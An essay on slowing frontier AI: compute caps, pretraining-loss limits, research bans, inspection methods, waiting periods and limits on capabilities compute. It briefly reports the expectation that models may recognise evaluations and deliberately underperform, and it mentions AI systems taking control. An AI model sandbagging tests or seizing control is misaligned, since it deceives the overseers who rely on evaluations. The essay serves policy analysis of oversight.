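The constant c is the number of points models gain each year when the loss of the base model stays the same. It was 6.9 points (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so progress at fixed loss was 52 percent as fast as their total progress (interval 35 to 75 percent).

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 156 for GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June. A year of progress at fixed loss would thus raise the score by slightly more than that four-month gain.

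Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for how each model splits text into tokens. The choice of text made little difference, which partly answers the worry that OpenAI's losses fell because it trained its newer models on more code. Loss and date together accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores, so loss carries a lot of information about capability, even for models with extensive post-training.

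The estimate covers 18 months and only open models. Many developers of open models can train on the outputs of stronger closed ones, which raises a finished model's score without changing its base model. Under a common limit, the closed models would improve more slowly and this source of progress would shrink, so the estimate may be too high. Ivanov stresses that it could also be too low. If companies could no longer improve their base models, they would concentrate on post-training and on letting models compute for longer, and might gain more than 6.9 points a year. He concludes that a loss limit can at most halve the speed of AI progress, if his results apply to the leading companies at all.

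As a rough calculation, if each unit of growth in the logarithm of efficiency adds 6.5 points, sixfold annual efficiency gains would add about 11.6 points a year under a fixed cap on raw compute, compared with 6.9 under a loss limit. A thousandfold margin corresponds to about 45 points, so the same forbidden capability would come within reach after 3.9 years under the cap on raw compute and 6.5 years under the loss limit. Across Ivanov's interval, the loss limit would last 5.0 to 9.4 years.

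That is a real improvement, but AI assistants can work on post-training as well as pretraining. If they doubled the pace of progress at fixed loss, the 6.5 years would shrink to a little over three. The margin might also be much smaller than a thousandfold. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could most likely build even smarter AI despite the limit.

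A government could add a separate limit on post-training compute, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, but better methods would weaken that limit as they would any other cap on operations.

### Methods that accumulate unused

Under a cap on operations, a developer can use a better method as soon as it finds one, whereas a loss limit forbids using the method to train a base model that predicts text better. The developer's researchers still have reason to look for such methods, so unused progress builds up. Larsen and colleagues consider this overhang a significant drawback of the proposal.

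If pretraining efficiency tripled each year, companies would have methods nine times as efficient after two years under the limit. By the same conversion as before, that gain would equal about 14 points on the capability index, nearly the difference between GPT-4o and o1. A company that broke the agreement could apply the whole gain in its next large run, and so could every company if the agreement ended. A thief or a careless employee could also pass the methods to a developer outside the agreement. Stein-Perlman says theft by China would probably end the slowdown suddenly.

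The unused methods also reduce the compute needed to reach the limit. A base model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²³ after 6.3 years of threefold annual gains, and 16 H100s could train it in 73 days. A loss limit stops better methods from making the legal base models stronger, but it doesn't keep training within clusters that inspectors can find. Someone with a small hidden cluster could eventually match the limit and then pass it without letting anyone measure the model.

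Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit. They examine a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They argue that extra time now is valuable even if some of the delayed progress happens quickly later. An overhang makes the limit harmful overall only if faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay did good. That need not happen, because the limit might last, or companies might lift it gradually.

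Other ways of slowing AI create overhangs too. Companies that move computing away from capabilities research can move it back, and companies that delay releasing models already have the stronger models. Larsen and colleagues also expect auditors to notice flagrant gaming, and think companies could amend a first standard as its faults appeared. In their view, a standard that doesn't cover post-training is incomplete, but it would be harmful only if it crowded out better rules. They think that risk is probably smaller than the benefit of having any real standard to build on.

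They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods, to keep the overhang from growing. Stein-Perlman is more critical of it and prefers limits on companies' research compute or delays in deployment. The case for accepting the overhang is good for a slowdown of a few months, but it weakens the longer governments rely on the limit, because each year adds to the gain that a single defection would release.

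### What an inspector would have to see

Heim and Koessler point out that an inspector can check raw compute before training and without learning trade secrets. A cap on effective compute or on a measured property of the model lacks one or both of these advantages.

| What the rule limits | When an inspector can check it | What the inspector needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Before and during training | Chip use and the planned size of the run | Better methods weaken it |
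| Effective compute | A forecast before training | Small test runs with the developer's method | Depends on the reference, test and scale |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Predictions on a test text, plus code and data to detect gaming | Misses post-training |
| Tested capability | Mostly after training | Access to the finished model and skilled testers | The dangerous model may already exist |

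An advantage of capping loss is that a developer can measure it at any point in pretraining. It usually falls smoothly, so an inspector could order a halt as a run approached the limit. Before the run, the developer could forecast the final loss from smaller models trained with the same method. The forecast might be wrong, but the inspector could correct it during training, which is not possible with a forecast of effective compute.

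Protecting the developer's secrets is more difficult. If the developer is honest, the inspector needs only a fresh test text and the probabilities the model assigns to it, which reveal neither the architecture nor the training data. But a dishonest developer could add noise to those probabilities or test a weaker model than the one it was training. To rule this out, the inspector would have to watch the training run and read the code and data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Even the loss is sensitive. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

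Inspectors could examine a developer's secret methods without disclosing them. Anthropic has announced plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Such evaluators could check a loss measurement inside the company and report only whether the model had crossed the limit. This could work among companies in one country. It would be much harder between the United States and China, because each government would have to let inspectors from the other country see methods that could help that country's developers.

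A limit on tested capability most directly restricts what governments want to prevent. It covers every stage of training, and better methods do not weaken it, whoever discovers them. But most tests need a finished model, and the results are imprecise. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a range from 159.3 to 165.8. A nearly threefold change in efficiency would move the score by the full width of that range. Pachocki thinks it is becoming harder to tell how capable a system is as it overtakes people in more respects. He also expects models to become more aware that they are being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test might do worse on purpose.

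Governments could combine these measures. They could set a limit on operations before a run, stop pretraining at an agreed loss, and test the model at intervals during post-training, with a ban on continuing once it reached a set score. The limit on loss would catch improvements in pretraining that the count of operations misses, and the tests would catch gains from reinforcement learning. To get a forbidden model through, developers would have to deceive inspectors about several things at once. But the arrangement would require far more access than counting chips, and it would work only where inspectors knew that someone was training a model.

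## Restricting the research itself

Lowering a cap or changing what it measures deals with better training methods only after someone has found them. If governments could stop developers from finding or using such methods, a fixed cap would remain effective. They could ban the research, keep AI systems out of it, or limit the compute that companies use for it. Each option would require supervising what people study, which is a much bigger step than counting chips.

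### What a research ban would cover

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They want to do it anyway because steady progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and because a single invention can bring years of progress at once with little warning. Today's models rely on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Scher and colleagues also worry that another approach might need so little compute that a cap would hardly matter. People learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods remain to be found.

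Article VIII of their draft restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It divides this research into controlled research, which governments must monitor and make available to the agreement's technical body, and prohibited research, which nobody may do. A Research Controls division within that body would decide which topics belong in each class.

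| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train | Restricted (controlled or prohibited) |
| Methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits | Restricted (controlled or prohibited) |
| Better design or manufacture of AI chips | Restricted (controlled or prohibited) |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using listed techniques only |
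| Research for a particular use, such as drug discovery or climate modelling | Free if it does not advance general abilities |
| Training runs below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Inference on existing models | Free, though inspectors check that large clusters are not training |

Better chips do not weaken a cap counted in FLOP, but Scher and colleagues include them because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

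The research rules apply to experiments of any size, so an experiment too small to need permission as a training run could still be illegal as research. Governments would also have to prevent people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and take reports from anyone who discovers a restricted method by accident. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

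### The list of approved methods

Some discoveries would happen despite a ban, but the list of approved techniques limits how useful they are. The technical body maintains the list, and inspectors check that the code for every run above 10²² FLOP uses only techniques on it. A list of forbidden techniques would not work, because it could not include methods that do not exist yet. An unlisted method in someone's code is also evidence of illegal research.

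The list can make a cap last much longer. Suppose the forbidden capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP with listed methods and the cap is 10²⁴. Under the cap alone, a developer needs a hundredfold gain in efficiency to reach the capability. If the list also restricts new methods to runs below 10²² FLOP, the developer needs a ten-thousandfold gain, which takes twice as long at any steady rate of progress. Lowering the cap to 10²² would give the same protection, but the list lets people keep training larger models with older methods.

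This works only if inspectors can recognise a new method. Training data is the weak point. Patel and Han found that better data contributed more than better recipes in small runs, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, warns that improvements in data could be hard to detect. Researchers have proposed ways for a developer to prove which data it used, but these are not ready. The technical body would also have to resist pressure to add efficient new methods to the list, because each one weakens the cap.

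### Keeping AI systems out of the research

A less drastic rule would let people continue AI research but restrict the AI systems that help them. At best, this would return research to the pace that people manage alone.

One way to enforce such a rule is to monitor inference. Automated classifiers would scan users' requests, the model's tool use and its answers, and flag restricted research. Many companies already screen for other prohibited uses, so Scher expects adding AI research to be fairly easy. Proving to outside inspectors that the screening covers all inference would be much harder. Inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to know about nearly every cluster that could run a capable model.

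Inspectors can also tell more easily whether chips are training a model than what a finished model is working on. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Inspectors could therefore make training impractical by installing slow cables, but this would not stop AI research assistants, which run on inference.

Governments could instead prevent developers from training models that are good at AI research. Scher's example is a rule that limits code to 5 percent of a model's training data and sets a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. The rule would also make models worse at ordinary programming. A low score would not prove that a model was harmless, because nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

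It is too late to keep existing models from gaining research skills. Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, so governments would have to control the use of such models and keep their parameters from spreading. Scher suggests that monitored chips could be limited to running models on an approved list, but techniques for removing a model's research skills or training it to refuse AI research are not yet robust.

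Automation makes enforcement harder in some ways and easier in others. A human researcher takes years to train, has colleagues and an employer, and can answer an inspector's questions. Anyone with the parameters of an AI system that can do research can run as many copies as their chips allow, and smaller models can run on consumer hardware. A secret project today needs both experts and compute, but once AI systems can do the research it will need only compute, so tracking a few thousand people would achieve little.

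Inspectors could read everything that an AI system doing research writes. Scher points out that such intensive monitoring raises fewer legal and ethical objections for AI systems than for people. AI systems can also help with inspections by reviewing far more code than people could and reporting only violations, which keeps a company's other secrets private. These advantages depend on whether the AI systems doing the research run on chips that inspectors know about.

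### Waiting periods for new models

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit AI research assistants to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI progresses, the more this rule restricts research, because older models fall further behind new ones. If progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one and the rule has little effect. The AI Futures Project argues that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

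At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar but much shorter wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants the law to require companies to wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

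A simple calculation supports Häggström. He supposes that, once AI systems start to improve themselves, six more generations of Claude would pass before they reached the level he is worried about. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, six waits of 60 to 90 days to 12 to 18 months, and six waits of nine months would add up to four and a half years. These totals are upper limits on the delay, since researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

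Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the proposal a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

### Limiting compute for capabilities research

A government that cannot say exactly which research is dangerous could limit how much research companies do. Larsen and Dean's plan for this, published in November 2026, begins with disclosure. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how long. It would then sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe a random sample of the projects it had not counted as capabilities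 work. The measurements Anthropic published in September were a first step towards such disclosure.

The second part of the plan is the limit on capabilities compute, which Larsen and Dean define as any compute that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes compute for experiments, generating and filtering data, training, and running the AI assistants that help with these tasks. It also includes compute for serving customers when the company later trains on the results. In their illustration, cutting the capabilities share to 20 percent lets the share for customers rise from 19 percent to 51 percent, so companies would have more to sell while doing less research.

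Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit would cause a one-year delay, but this holds only if companies do little capabilities research outside the limit. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, so governments should use the year to set up something more durable, such as the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted.

The AI Futures Project earlier modelled a stricter rule under which companies spend 70 percent of their compute on customers, 25 percent on safety research and 5 percent on capabilities research. The modellers assumed that the safety research would leak, advancing capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so half of the remaining capabilities progress would come from safety research. They also found that most of the delay from a fixed percentage comes while models are still relatively weak, when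 they think extra time is least valuable.

A limit like this needs a definition of capabilities research that companies cannot easily bend. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for it:

- Restricting the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially.
- It must still do so when companies relabel or adjust their work.
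- Experts must largely agree on how it classifies a given activity.

Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research would meet all three, but would leave no compute for safety research or customers. Westover and Sheffield therefore allow exceptions and accept that some cases will be unclear. In those cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

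They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This makes sense for accounting, but it exposes a weakness in any limit on compute. Some of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took almost no compute, and AI assistants' thinking takes little, so a company could classify all of this work correctly and still fit it under the limit. The limit mainly slows ideas that need large experiments.

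Larsen and Dean do not consider their basic auditing method robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a strict limit would have strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional measures could keep the measurement error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15 percent of its compute for research could be using 21 percent. Research would then go about 18 percent faster than intended, by the rule that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. That is tolerable for a limit meant to gain a year.

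The AI Futures Project suggests another way to discourage companies from disguising capabilities work as safety research, which is to make them publish the results and most of the code from that research. A company that used its safety-research compute to improve its models would then pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its rivals. But any efficient method from this work would be available to everyone, including people with clusters too small to monitor, so publication suits a short slowdown better than a lasting cap.

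Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether compute for safety has to come from capabilities research. In Gan's economic model, a company can also take it from customers. If going at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts that chance to 51 percent; a 25 percent chance falls to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research did less than one percentage point better. For someone whose only goal is more safety research, this is a good argument against the reallocation plan. But taking compute from customers would not help preserve a cap, because it leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged.

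Audited accounts are useful even if a government chooses a different restriction. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, observes that a company could evade almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody checks. For example, an auditor enforcing a waiting period must know about all the company's chips to be sure none is running the new model for research. Lifland also argues for slowing research as well as training runs, since delaying only the runs would create an overhang of unused methods.

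### What inspectors could check

Scher, the draft agreement's lead author, has since catalogued 28 ways to verify or support restrictions on AI research. Some are meant to uncover secret projects, some to monitor known AI companies and declared chips, and some to keep powerful models and methods from spreading.

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could reward whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.

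Known companies are easier to watch. Inspectors could work inside them full-time, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Automated tools could review the companies' code and the work of their AI assistants, and companies could register research plans in advance. Inspectors could also test new models for gains that the permitted methods do not explain. Such a gain would justify further investigation but would not prove a violation, because nobody can predict precisely how capable a training run will make a model.

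Governments could start interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers almost at once, but most ways of verifying what chips are doing still need a lot of development.

The number of people involved is manageable for now. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier development. Wider definitions soon cover too many people to manage, since tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

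Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less hardware than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Methods that work best in large runs are harder to develop in secret, because researchers have to test them at a larger scale. But a low cap already blocks much of the benefit of those methods, so the main threat to such a cap is research on methods that work well in small runs, which inspectors would have the most difficulty finding.

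A ban could still work without catching everyone. Most people and companies avoid illegal work, and investors would withdraw their money. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its level before the agreement, and calls this figure speculative.

How much a research ban would extend a cap's life depends on whether the remaining effort grows. In the earlier example, research effort and efficiency both triple every year, and each discovery makes the next one harder. If a ban cut effort to 10 percent and effort then stayed level, efficiency would take about nine years to double. If the illegal effort instead tripled every year, a cap with a hundredfold margin would last 6.3 years, compared with 4.2 without the ban. With the same growth, even a cut to 1 percent would extend the cap's life to only 8.4 years.

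Human researchers who risk prison are unlikely to triple their efforts every year, but AI researchers running on hidden chips might. A research ban would therefore work far better if governments also kept research-capable models away from anyone who would use them illegally. The ban would also be easier to introduce before such models have spread.

### Freedom of inquiry

Governments have restricted research before, though seldom so broadly. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. A 1979 case might have led to a decision, but the government dropped its attempt to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Scientists have also accepted limits voluntarily. In 1975, scientists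 at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out some especially dangerous experiments.

Scher and colleagues cite these precedents, along with American export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996. The cryptography rules are also a warning, because a government that treats a general-purpose technology as a weapon can hold back a lot of harmless work. Cryptography now protects everyday payments and messages. Machine learning has more everyday uses than cryptography, and far more people know how to do it than ever knew how to design a bomb.

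Governments could also abuse surveillance of researchers, and Scher warns that they could use some of the 28 measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The draft's defenders reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, perhaps one to ten people would control it. That reply will persuade only people who expect superintelligence soon. A stronger reply is that governments can start with the less intrusive measures. Whistleblower protection threatens nobody's privacy, and automated checks can report suspected violations without showing officials the rest of a researcher's writing.

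### Lost benefits

Slowing research delays useful discoveries, and some people will die waiting for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still argues for a slower pace so that work on preventing the risks can keep up, but he considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

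The draft agreement would let people keep using existing models and developing AI for medicine and other specific uses. That would preserve much of the benefit, since the models of late 2026 can already do valuable scientific work that few people have had time to exploit. But some cures may depend on more capable general models, and its authors admit that their plan gives up beneficial capabilities. They are prepared for a halt of decades. A year's delay under Larsen and Dean's plan would sacrifice much less, and companies would spend the year serving more customers.

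### Unclear boundaries

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what slowing AI would mean in practice, and that supporting the idea is easier than defending any of the flawed ways of doing it. Research restrictions are a good example of this difficulty, since a better optimiser for medical models may work just as well for general ones. The draft restricts methods that would "dramatically" reduce the compute needed for dangerous systems, but researchers often have to run the experiment to learn how much compute a method saves.

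Advance rulings would help honest researchers, who could register a plan and learn from officials whether it was legal before they began. Officials would still make mistakes, and the consequences would depend on the type of restriction. A wrong classification under a criminal ban could send a scientist to prison or leave a dangerous method legal, while under a compute limit it would use up a little of a company's allowance. The broad definition that Westover and Sheffield prefer is therefore reasonable for a compute limit but would be harsh in criminal law. A government could keep criminal penalties for clear cases, such as deliberately developing methods to evade the cap, and regulate the rest through compute.

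### Secret state programmes

A government might sign an agreement and continue the research in secret. The draft allows inspections of suspicious sites, and the host country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours. But the executive council must approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and informants.

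Scher and colleagues think these would probably notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but might miss a handful of people working on a different approach to AI. Violations could also be discovered too late. In its critique of Plan A, an international deal under which countries would destroy a violator's chips, Forethought warns that if detecting a violation took several days, an intelligence explosion might already be over. Forethought is assuming that the country has enormous numbers of chips, and AI systems that can already do the research, which is another reason to restrict research before AI can fully automate it.

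If the United States restricted research without other countries doing the same, it would have limited time before China caught up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Catching up would take longer than the present gap because Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods. A secret programme under an international ban would also progress more slowly, because with no new research to copy it would have to make its own discoveries. The more chips and people it needed for that, the more likely other governments would be to find it.
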